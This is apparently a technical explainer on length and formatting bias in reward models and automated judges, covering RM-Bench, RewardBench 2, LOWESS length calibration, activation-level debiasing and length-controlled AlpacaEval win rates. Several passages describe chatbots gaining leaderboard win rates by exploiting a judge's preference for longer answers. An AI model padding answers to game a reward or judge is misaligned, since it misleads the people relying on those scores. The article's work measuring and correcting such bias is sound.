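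Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average in the 2024 paper, at 70.1%. The chat domain has 183 prompts, which give 549 comparisons at each level of difficulty. The model got 520 of the easy ones right (94.7%), 439 of the normal ones (80.0%) and 186 of the hard ones (33.9%). Both answers in a normal comparison have the same style, so that result shows the model can usually distinguish the correct answer from the one with a factual error. In about two thirds of the hard comparisons, the wrong answer's extra detail or formatting outweighed its error.

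These are the results for some of the models across all four domains, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |
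| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 71.5 |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a much better guide to bias than the average. A bonus for detail and formatting raises easy accuracy and lowers hard accuracy, and the two changes largely cancel in the average. The first two models have almost the same average, but their gaps differ by more than 11 points.

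The gap between easy and hard accuracy can also reveal a preference for short answers, but RewardBench can't detect that preference. SOLAR, a chatbot trained with DPO whose own probabilities serve as the rewards, was more accurate when the right answer was the plainer one. Three other models in the paper's full results were also more accurate on hard pairs than easy ones, while the remaining 32 had the usual pattern of higher easy accuracy.

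FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 99.4% on RewardBench's Chat subset and 83.6 overall, the third-highest total among open models in the 2024 paper. But on RM-Bench's chat items, it got only 18.6% of the hard comparisons right, compared with 93.3% of the easy ones.

### What RM-Bench's gap measures

The gap between easy and hard accuracy doesn't isolate length, because hard accuracy combines three cells, and in two of them the wrong answer has Markdown formatting. The third compares a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one, both in plain text. Liu and colleagues use only that cell to study length.

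How much the length varies also depends on the domain. The table shows the average length of the right answers in tokens.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

A detailed chat answer is almost nine times as long as a concise one, but a detailed code answer is only 25% longer, so a reward model that strongly favors longer answers could show little sign of it on code. The rewriting also doesn't seem to have separated formatting from content well. In the safety domain, removing the Markdown cut the average correct answer from 385 tokens to 172, far more than deleting symbols would explain, so some of the text must have been removed too.

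Even the normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, which slightly disadvantages a reward model that favors longer answers.

A model's preference can also change with the subject. In chat, InternLM2-20B-Reward got 92.4% of the easy comparisons right and 23.7% of the hard ones. In mathematics, it got 64.9% and 67.4% right, so the gap disappeared. A single bonus per character, as in the formula above, describes such a model poorly.

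RM-Bench's scores also come from 2024 reward models, and current models may have different biases or smaller gaps than those in the table. Skywork's 2024 model led RM-Bench but scored 73.1 on the newer RewardBench 2 in 2025, while an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's next generation scored 84.1.

### EvalBiasBench and reWordBench

EvalBiasBench, a 2024 test set for biases in judge models, has a subset of 17 items on length. Huang and colleagues treat high accuracy on this subset as a sign of a weak preference for long answers. Using the subset and a measure called gameability, they found that eight of ten leading reward models had a strong length bias. Gameability is how much a chatbot's win rate changes when someone tells it to be concise or verbose. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the 17 items and gameability was −0.88, so models with low accuracy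 were usually the easiest to influence through length.

That is a good result for such a small test, but each of the 17 items is worth almost 6 percentage points, and a model that guessed at random would usually score between 29% and 71%. The subset can therefore identify a severe preference for long answers, but it can't rank models with mild ones. If the right answers are mostly the shorter ones, as Huang and colleagues' reading implies, a model that simply favours short answers would also do well, as it would on Chat Hard.

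InternLM2-20B-Reward is one of the two models in which Huang and colleagues found no severe length bias, yet its gap between easy and hard accuracy on RM-Bench's chat items is almost 69 points. This could be because the model rewards Markdown more than length. It may also reward the additional information in a detailed answer but not padding. RM-Bench's headline figures don't separate formatting from length, but the accuracy for its one length-only hard cell would help to do so.

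reWordBench, from 2025, takes a different approach. According to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, it starts from RewardBench's prompts and alters the surface of the text, for example by adding typos or paraphrasing. If a reward model ranks the original pair correctly and the altered pair incorrectly, its judgement depended on wording that shouldn't matter. This can catch a reward model that is sensitive to small changes in length along with other changes in wording. But a reward model that adds the same bonus for every character could pass easily, because a typo barely changes the length and a paraphrase need not change it much. Testing for length in this way would require transformations that pad or shorten an answer while preserving its meaning.

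### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right answer the highest reward, so random scoring gets 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several right answers.

Having three wrong answers makes the test stricter. A reward model that ranks a given wrong answer above the right one 10% of the time would get only 0.9³, or 73%, of the items right if these mistakes were independent. A length bonus also has three chances to lift a wrong answer above the right one. But the accuracy doesn't show whether length caused a mistake, because Malik and colleagues don't vary length deliberately or describe matching answers by length.

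The way they built each domain gives some idea of how length might matter:

- **Safety** (450 prompts) sets one refusal against three answers that comply. Since refusals tend to be short, a preference for short answers probably helps.
- **Precise instruction following** (160 prompts) adds a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". All four answers come from the same model, which should keep their general quality and style similar, though not necessarily their length.
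- **Factuality** (475 prompts) mixes ordinary mistakes with ones that a model made on instruction. The examples in the paper have small errors deep inside long answers, so a reward model has little reason to prefer either length.
- **Focus** (495 prompts) sets a relevant answer against three answers to altered versions of the prompt, much like Chat Hard. Whether it shares Chat Hard's tilt towards short answers depends on the lengths of the answers, which the construction method doesn't fix.

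The last domain is mathematics (183 prompts), where the right answer is the one most samples from a pool of models agree on, after a manual check. Applying the pick-the-shorter rule to all five domains would be an easy way to find out which favour short answers. With four answers per prompt, a result well above 25% would mean that the right answer tends to be the shortest. A result well below 25% would be harder to interpret, because the right answer could be either the longest or of middling length.

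Ties comes closest to testing the size of rewards as well as their order. Its 102 prompts include "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

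Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to red, 4.6 to green, 4.2 to violet and 3.0 to brown, which isn't in the rainbow. The model meets the condition because the lowest-scored right answer is 1.2 points above the wrong one, while the right answers differ by at most 0.8. If red got 9.0 instead, every right answer would still outscore brown, but the right answers would differ by up to 4.8 points and the model would fail. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number wouldn't change either result. The condition can therefore detect uneven gaps between rewards but not rewards that are all too large for the KL penalty.

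In principle, a length bonus could make a model fail the condition by widening the score gap between equally good answers. The rainbow question is unlikely to show this because its answers are too similar in length. A bonus of 0.002 points per character would give "violet" only 0.006 points more than "red", but it would add 2 points to an essay that is 1,000 characters longer than another.

Ties also has a limited effect on the total RewardBench 2 score, because it is one of six equally weighted domains and the margin condition is only part of the Ties score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest total in the 2025 paper, 84.1, with 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a judge model, scored 90.1 on Ties but 82.1 in total. Its lead of almost 9 points on Ties raised its total by only about 1.5 points, and its lower scores elsewhere outweighed that gain.

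A version of Ties with answers of very different lengths would test for a length bonus more directly. RM-Bench already has some of the material, a concise and a detailed version of the same right answer to every prompt, but its accuracy measures never compare the two. A tester could divide the difference between their rewards by the typical margin between right and wrong answers in the same style. This ratio would measure the value of extra length relative to correctness and could be compared across reward models. The test would still need human judgement, because for some prompts the detailed answer is better and deserves the higher reward.

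## Correcting rewards for length after scoring

In length calibration, developers use scores a reward model has already given to estimate any bonus it adds for length, then subtract that bonus. They need answers with their lengths and rewards, but no retraining or new preference labels. Huang and colleagues introduced a version that several later papers use as a baseline. It raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by about 3 points on average. But always picking the shorter answer beats chance on RewardBench, so some of this gain may not come from removing a bias.

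### Splitting a reward into quality and length

The method treats each reward as a sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

Here |y| is the answer's length in characters, b is the length term, and r* is the calibrated reward, the score the answer would have received without the length term. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the observed margin is the calibrated margin plus b(|A|) − b(|B|), and the task is to estimate that last difference.

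Many combinations of r* and b would produce the same rewards, so Huang and colleagues need three assumptions to tell them apart:

- Independence: whatever the lengths of two answers, the expected calibrated margin between them is zero. One answer can still be much better than another, but length doesn't predict which.
- Density: the collection has enough answers near every length.
- Smoothness: the length term changes slowly, so that answers of similar length get a similar bonus. Formally, the difference between two bonuses is at most a constant K times the difference in length.

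The correction depends mainly on the independence assumption, under which answers of 1,800 characters, for example, are on average no better than answers of 900. If a reward model gives the longer ones 1.1 points more on average, the whole 1.1 points must then be bias. The other two assumptions make it possible to estimate those averages from a limited number of answers.

### From a local average to a regression

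The simplest estimate of the bonus at a given length is the average reward of all answers within d characters of that length. Huang and colleagues set d to the average length difference between the two answers in a pair, and leave a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fall within this window. A small d makes the average noisy because the window contains few answers, but a large d treats the bonus as constant over lengths where it may change a lot.

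Their main method replaces the average with locally weighted regression, in a robust form called LOWESS that statisticians use to draw smooth curves through scatterplots:

1. For an answer of length c, take the fraction f of all answers that are closest to it in length. This fraction is the bandwidth.
2. Give each of them a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is now its distance from c in characters and D is the largest distance in the group. An answer at half the maximum distance gets a weight of 0.67, and one at nine tenths gets 0.02.
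3. Fit a straight line of reward against length, using these weights, and read off its value at c. Doing this for every answer produces a curve, m.
4. Measure how far each reward lies from the curve (e) and find the median of these distances (s). Multiply each answer's weight by (1 − (e/6s)²)², or by zero if e is more than 6s, and fit the lines again.

Repeating step 4, three times by default, keeps a few extreme rewards from distorting the curve. The calibrated reward is the original reward minus the curve's value at the answer's length.

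Huang and colleagues use a bandwidth of 0.9 on RewardBench, which has only 5,970 answers, so each fit includes almost all of the answers and the curve can bend only gently. For collections of 150,000 answers or more, they use a bandwidth of one third. Calibrating 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a reward of 3.0, and answer B has 900 characters and a reward of 2.4, so A leads by 0.6. If the curve's value is 2.6 at 1,800 characters and 1.5 at 900, the difference in length alone predicts a larger lead of 1.1. Subtracting the curve's values gives calibrated rewards of 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so B now leads by 0.5.

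A setting γ controls the strength of the correction:

calibrated margin = r(A) − r(B) − γ × (m(|A|) − m(|B|)).

The method changes nothing when γ is 0 and subtracts the whole estimated difference when γ is 1. In the example, A still wins by 0.05 when γ is 0.5, and B wins by 0.94 when γ is 1.4. The preference switches from A to B when γ is about 0.55.

### The fixed penalty and the scale of rewards

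A cruder but widely used correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues subtract 0.001 points per character, a value from earlier work. In the example, this subtracts 1.8 points from A and 0.9 from B, so the margin becomes −0.3 and the preference flips here too. The two methods agree because the curve rises by 1.1 points over 900 characters, or about 0.0012 per character, which happens to be close to 0.001.

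The agreement disappears if the same reward model reports its scores on another scale:

| Scale of the rewards | Original margin | After regression (γ = 1) | After penalty of 0.001 per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Ten times larger | +6.0 | −5.0 | +5.1 |
| Ten times smaller | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.84 |

When the rewards are rescaled, the regression's curve scales with them, so the corrected rewards still rank the answers in the same order. The length penalty does not scale with the rewards, so it has almost no effect when they are large and almost always selects the shorter answer when they are small.

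The same length penalty can be large for one reward model and small for another, because the margins between their scores differ. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the average margin between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 for five reward models. The margin was 2.81 for a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and 10.68 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3. A penalty of 0.001 per character subtracts 1 point for an extra 1,000 characters, which is more than a third of the first margin but less than a tenth of the second.

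The same penalty can therefore be far too strong for one reward model and reasonable for another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used two small reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. With GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, the preferred answer was the longer one in 54.9% of pairs before the penalty and 25.7% after it, which is a strong preference for short answers. With FsfairX, a Llama-based model, the share fell from 63.2% to 41.1%.

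The penalty also depends on how much the answers differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs do, so a penalty that suits RewardBench will usually lower the longer answer's reward by more on AlpacaEval. The penalty also assumes that the reward model favours longer answers. If the model prefers short answers, the penalty strengthens that preference. A fitted curve slopes downwards in this case, so the correction raises the rewards of long answers.

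### The RewardBench results

Huang and colleagues tested 33 Bradley–Terry reward models from the August 2024 RewardBench leaderboard, using the same settings for all of them. The regression alone raised the overall score by 2.93 points on average, and applying the fixed penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. Five models lost accuracy with the regression alone and four with the combination, but none lost more than about 1 point. After the combined correction, nine models scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo did as a judge.

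The 0.18-point difference between the two versions is hard to explain. Subtracting a penalty that is linear in length changes each reward and the fitted curve at that length by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. Under the algorithm as written, the two versions should therefore produce identical results. Subtracting the penalty after the regression would change the results, because it would make the total correction stronger. The safer figure for the regression alone is 2.93.

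The results don't depend much on the bandwidth. The regression's average gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points as the bandwidth varied from 0.1 to 1.0, and wider bandwidths reduced both the largest gains and the largest losses. The method also improved accuracy when it had only a few hundred answers.

The regression reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length across the models from 0.293 to 0.023. The local average reduced it to 0.039 and the fixed penalty only to 0.209. But the regression produces a low correlation almost by construction. It fits a curve to the rewards and subtracts that curve from the same rewards, so what is left has little relation to length whether or not the original relation was a bias.

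The method reversed few preferences in models with little length bias and many in models with a strong one. This is a practical advantage over the fixed penalty, whose effect depended much less on the model's bias.

Gains were smaller on 46 chatbots trained with DPO, whose own probabilities serve as the rewards. The regression raised their scores by about 1.6 points on average. The fixed penalty had no effect on most of them because their rewards are large numbers. The local average improved most of them but lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's score from 71.5 to 49.9, which is about chance.

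Huang and colleagues also applied the regression to formatting, replacing the number of characters with the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. This gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so the two corrections overlap, and the combined regression treats typical differences in formatting and length as equally important.

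### Quality that goes with length

The curve is fitted to the rewards of the test answers, without the labels that mark which answer in each pair is the chosen one. The gain therefore can't come from leaked labels. But the curve depends on the mix of answers in the benchmark, so the same answer could get a different calibrated reward in another collection.

What the curve estimates is the average reward at each length. By the method's own equation, that average has two parts:

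m(c) = b(c) + q(c),

where q(c) is the average calibrated reward of answers of length c. Subtracting m removes both parts and leaves r* − q(c), which measures how good an answer is compared with other answers of the same length. This equals the calibrated reward, up to a constant, only if q is flat, and independence is the assumption that makes it flat.

On RewardBench, q probably isn't flat. Always picking the shorter answer beats chance there, so length predicts which answer is better. Huang and colleagues point this out and conclude that an ideal reward on this benchmark should correlate slightly negatively with length. Their experiment with γ supports this conclusion, since the average gain was highest at γ = 1.4 rather than at γ = 1, where the correlation is about zero.

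The assumption's failure could produce this number. Suppose a reward model adds 0.0035 points per character while true quality on the benchmark falls by 0.001 points per character. The regression then finds a slope of only 0.0025 points per character. Subtracting that slope once makes the rewards neutral on length, when they should slightly favour short answers. Subtracting 1.4 times the slope removes the full 0.0035 and leaves the correct slope of −0.001.

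The same optimum could also arise because a preference for short answers can raise a RewardBench score even if the reward model had no length bias. We therefore can't infer the size of the bias from the best γ on RewardBench. Choosing γ this way also requires the benchmark's labels, which the basic method doesn't need, so the value of 1.4 is tuned to RewardBench, and the headline results don't use it.

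The results on Chat Hard can be explained in the same two ways. Across the reward models, the correlation between a model's original preference for length and its gain from calibration was 0.76 on Chat Hard and 0.47 on RewardBench as a whole. A method that removes length bias should help the most biased models most. But calibration also pushes those models furthest towards short answers, and almost any push in that direction raises accuracy on Chat Hard. Before calibration, models with a stronger length preference scored only somewhat worse on Chat Hard (a correlation of −0.28), which suggests that length bias was not the main reason for low scores there.

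Huang and colleagues regard independence as reasonable for a general set of prompts and recommend adjusting γ where it fails, for example if every prompt asks for brevity. It can fail badly on reasoning problems. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined 16,384 sampled answers and their scores from a critic, a model that predicts during training how well an answer will turn out. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while the share of correct answers fell almost in parallel, from 0.92 to 0.14. Fitting a curve to these scores and subtracting it would remove nearly the whole decline as if it were length bias, and with it most of the critic's information about correctness.

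The strength of the correction also affected answer length after training. In the same paper, a policy trained on the uncorrected score shortened its answers by 35.2%, while one trained on the fully corrected score lengthened them by 33.6%. Of the four strengths tested, an intermediate one changed length the least, shortening answers by 4.2%.

The regression removes the part of the reward that length predicts, which usually raises accuracy on RewardBench. These results do not establish that the regression recovers a true reward.

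### Tests that don't favour short answers

A fairer test separates the pairs in which the right answer is longer from those in which it is shorter. Shinoda and colleagues did this on the part of RewardBench that they hadn't used for tuning. For FsfairX, the regression raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% where the right answer was shorter and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. If both groups count equally, accuracy still rises, from 86.5% to 89.7%. So for this reward model, the regression corrected real mistakes caused by length, and a surplus of short right answers doesn't explain the gain.

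GRM was already nearly balanced, scoring 89.3% where the right answer was shorter and 89.9% where it was longer. The regression changed these to 88.4% and 90.6%, widening the gap from 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

RM-Bench has as many easy comparisons as hard ones, so leaning towards short answers brings no automatic gain. Shinoda and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus hard |
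|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | −20.4 |
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 32.8 |
| GRM, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 2.6 |

On GRM, the regression nearly closed the gap between easy and hard comparisons and raised overall accuracy by about 1 point. On FsfairX, it overcorrected. The calibrated model was 20 points more accurate when the right answer was the plainer one, and its overall accuracy didn't change because the regression introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

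The fixed penalty did at least as well on overall accuracy for both models, although it removed much less of the gap. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much bias a correction has removed. A penalty of 0.001 is still not a good general choice, given what it did to GRM's preferences among the five answers per prompt. Both methods also change how formatting affects scores on RM-Bench, because the answers with Markdown are usually the longest.

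### One curve for every prompt

One possible cause of such overcorrection is that the method fits a single curve to answers from all prompts. Rewards include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, and pooling the prompts doesn't cancel it.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per character. One prompt asks for a simple fact, and its answers have 200 and 400 characters and rewards of 5.2 and 5.4. Another asks for an essay, and its answers have 2,000 and 2,200 characters and rewards of 2.0 and 2.2. A straight line fitted to all four points slopes downwards, by about 0.0017 points per character, because the essays have lower rewards. Subtracting that line therefore adds 0.0017 points per character to every answer. This removes the correlation between length and reward across the four answers, but it raises the length bonus within each prompt from 0.001 to 0.0027 points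 per character.

If the longer answers came from a prompt with high rewards, the correction would instead be too strong. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so either error affects the comparisons they rely on. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across prompts but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 within prompts.

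A controlled experiment by Fein and colleagues shows that the pooled correlation can have the wrong sign. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the short and long versions to an incorrect answer. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer reward models chose it less often, so they penalised verbosity. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

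Length calibration dates from 2024, when the leading reward models mostly favoured long answers. Applying it without checks is riskier for newer models whose developers have already tried to remove that preference. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, already marks down long answers, at least in mathematics, but its rewards on RewardBench 2 rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A curve fitted to those rewards would slope upwards, and subtracting it would mark down long answers even further.

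### Corrections inside the reward model

Later methods change the reward model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing a reward, rather than its weights or the final score. Because these methods don't rely on character counts, they can in principle treat padding and useful detail differently.

Fein and colleagues use their short and long correct answers to find a direction in the final layer that represents verbosity. They subtract the average activations for the short answers from the average for the long ones and scale the result to a unit vector p. They then replace a new answer's activations h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p. This works whether the model rewards or penalises verbosity.

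On RewardBench 2, the correction cut the DeBERTa-based model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the largest losses for the DeBERTa-based model (26.4% to 24.2%) and the Allen Institute's model (79.8% to 77.9%). Fein and colleagues aimed to show only that accuracy wouldn't fall by more than 5 points, which is a loose standard given that their five-model average changed by less than 1. Still, removing a bias need not raise accuracy on a benchmark where the bias causes few mistakes.

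*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for Markdown formatting. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Using 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown and one without, it identifies the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting and sets them to zero. Across six reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on easy ones, while overall accuracy rose by about half a point.

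Their comparison with a blunter method shows that such changes can easily damage a reward model in ways that hard accuracy doesn't reveal. The blunter method, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations, raised the hard accuracy of an older Skywork model from 47.3% to 81.5%. But the model's accuracy on normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, so it had lost most of its ability to recognise the correct answer.

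CIRM, the method of Shinoda and colleagues, identifies neurons whose activations rise or fall with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so that it contributes the same amount to every answer's reward. This is meant to estimate what the margin would be if both answers were alike in these features. CIRM changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. Unlike the regression, it needs labels, which Shinoda and colleagues used to choose the number of neurons by accuracy on 500 RewardBench items.

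On the remaining RewardBench items, CIRM raised GRM's accuracy from 88.96% to 89.13% and FsfairX's from 86.68% to 86.80%. The regression lowered GRM's accuracy to 88.71% but raised FsfairX's to 90.08%. On RM-Bench, CIRM lowered GRM's accuracy on easy comparisons from 86.7% to 86.2% and raised it on hard ones from 45.7% to 47.6%. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.0% on easy comparisons and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% on hard ones.

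Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as debiasing without the usual trade-off between easy and hard comparisons. The GRM results give some support for this. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on hard comparisons and fell by 0.5 on easy ones, but a gap of almost 39 points remains between the two. For FsfairX, the gap grew slightly. When FsfairX picked the best and worst of five answers, it preferred the longer one in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it, so CIRM avoided the trade-off there mainly by leaving the length preference almost unchanged.

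## Length-controlled win rates from automated judges

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a judge model compares each chatbot's answers with a baseline's. Its 805 instructions resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two answers but didn't adjust for length at first, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, since chatbots could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's.

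### How the regression works

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the chatbot's answer) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ).

As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it are:

- **Model (θ):** how much better or worse the chatbot is than the baseline overall, in the judge's view.
- **Length (φ · tanh(d/s)):** d is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh is 0 at 0, 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, and never exceeds 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this chatbot follow length.
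- **Instruction (ψ · γ):** γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much the chatbot's results depend on it. A baseline that is unusually good at code, for example, is harder to beat on coding instructions.

Setting d to zero removes the length term, so the length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ · γ) over the 805 instructions. Like the ordinary win rate, it gives the baseline 50% against itself, and if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time.

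Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every instruction from all the chatbots together. They then keep those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each chatbot separately, so adding a new chatbot to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores.

For each chatbot, φ comes from comparing instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's with those where it was shorter. φ is positive if the judge favours the chatbot more often when its answer is longer, after allowing for the instruction's difficulty. If a chatbot's answers are always longer by about the same amount, φ is hard to separate from θ.

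The regression predicts the win rate at equal length from the existing answers and judgments. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averages 1,140 characters per answer and the baseline averages 2,049, so the controlled win rate is a prediction about answers nearly twice as long as the ones GPT-4 wrote.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline, so θ and ψ are zero, but all its answers are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. Since σ(0.61) is about 0.65, the chatbot's raw win rate is 65%. Setting the length term to zero gives a controlled win rate of 50%. If the answers were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's instead of one, the raw win rate would rise only to 68%, and no amount of extra length could raise it above 69%.

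Suppose a chatbot starts out worse than the baseline, with θ at −1.0 and answers of equal length. Its raw and length-controlled win rates are both 27%. Preference tuning improves θ to −0.8 and makes the answers one standard deviation longer. With φ at 0.8, the raw win rate rises to 45%, but the controlled win rate rises only to 31%. About four fifths of the gain in the raw win rate came from length.

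The tuned chatbot would overtake a rival with equal-length answers and a 40% win rate on the raw leaderboard, but not on the length-controlled one. A chatbot can therefore rank lower under length control than on the raw leaderboard even though its tuning produced a real gain.

### Telling chatbots to be brief or verbose

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six chatbots with their standard prompts, with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates in per cent:

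| Chatbot | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
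| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 1.6, so the correction removed almost 90% of the gain. Mixtral's gain disappeared. Claude 2.1 gained 8.7 points raw and 5.0 after the correction. Some of the remaining gain could be real, because a chatbot may include more useful information when asked for detail. It could also be length bias that the regression missed. Nobody rated these answers by hand, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

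A chatbot's gameability is the standard deviation of its three win rates divided by their average. Length control reduced gameability from 26% to 10% (the paper's text gives the first figure as 25%).

Dividing by the average makes the improvement look larger for some chatbots than it does in percentage points. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the difference between the concise and verbose win rates fell only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, but its average win rate rose from 16% to 29%, so its gameability fell from about 35% to 18%. The raw difference understates the effect, though, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds at low win rates. On the log-odds scale, which the regression uses, the difference shrank by about 42%. The correction clearly reduces the effect of these prompts, but for several chatbots a substantial part of it remains.

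### Which chatbots moved on the leaderboard

The length correction mostly helped proprietary chatbots on the March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, because their answers tended to be shorter. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models tuned on preference data.

| Chatbot | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in points | Change in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
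| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +11.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +14.4 | +20 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8 | 27.6 | +5.8 | −1 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −4.9 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −3.5 | −8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −2.4 | −8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1,364 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −7 |

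The Snorkel model led the June 2023 GPT-4 by 19 points on raw win rate and trailed it by 0.2 points after the correction. Most of that reversal came from GPT-4, which gained 14.4 points while the Snorkel model lost 4.9. Samba-CoE-v0.2 gained almost 6 points but dropped a place because its competitors gained more.

The correction also depends on more than average length. Claude 3 Opus and Guanaco 7B wrote answers of nearly the same length, but the correction changed Opus's win rate and not Guanaco's. The judge seldom preferred Guanaco's answers, whatever their length.

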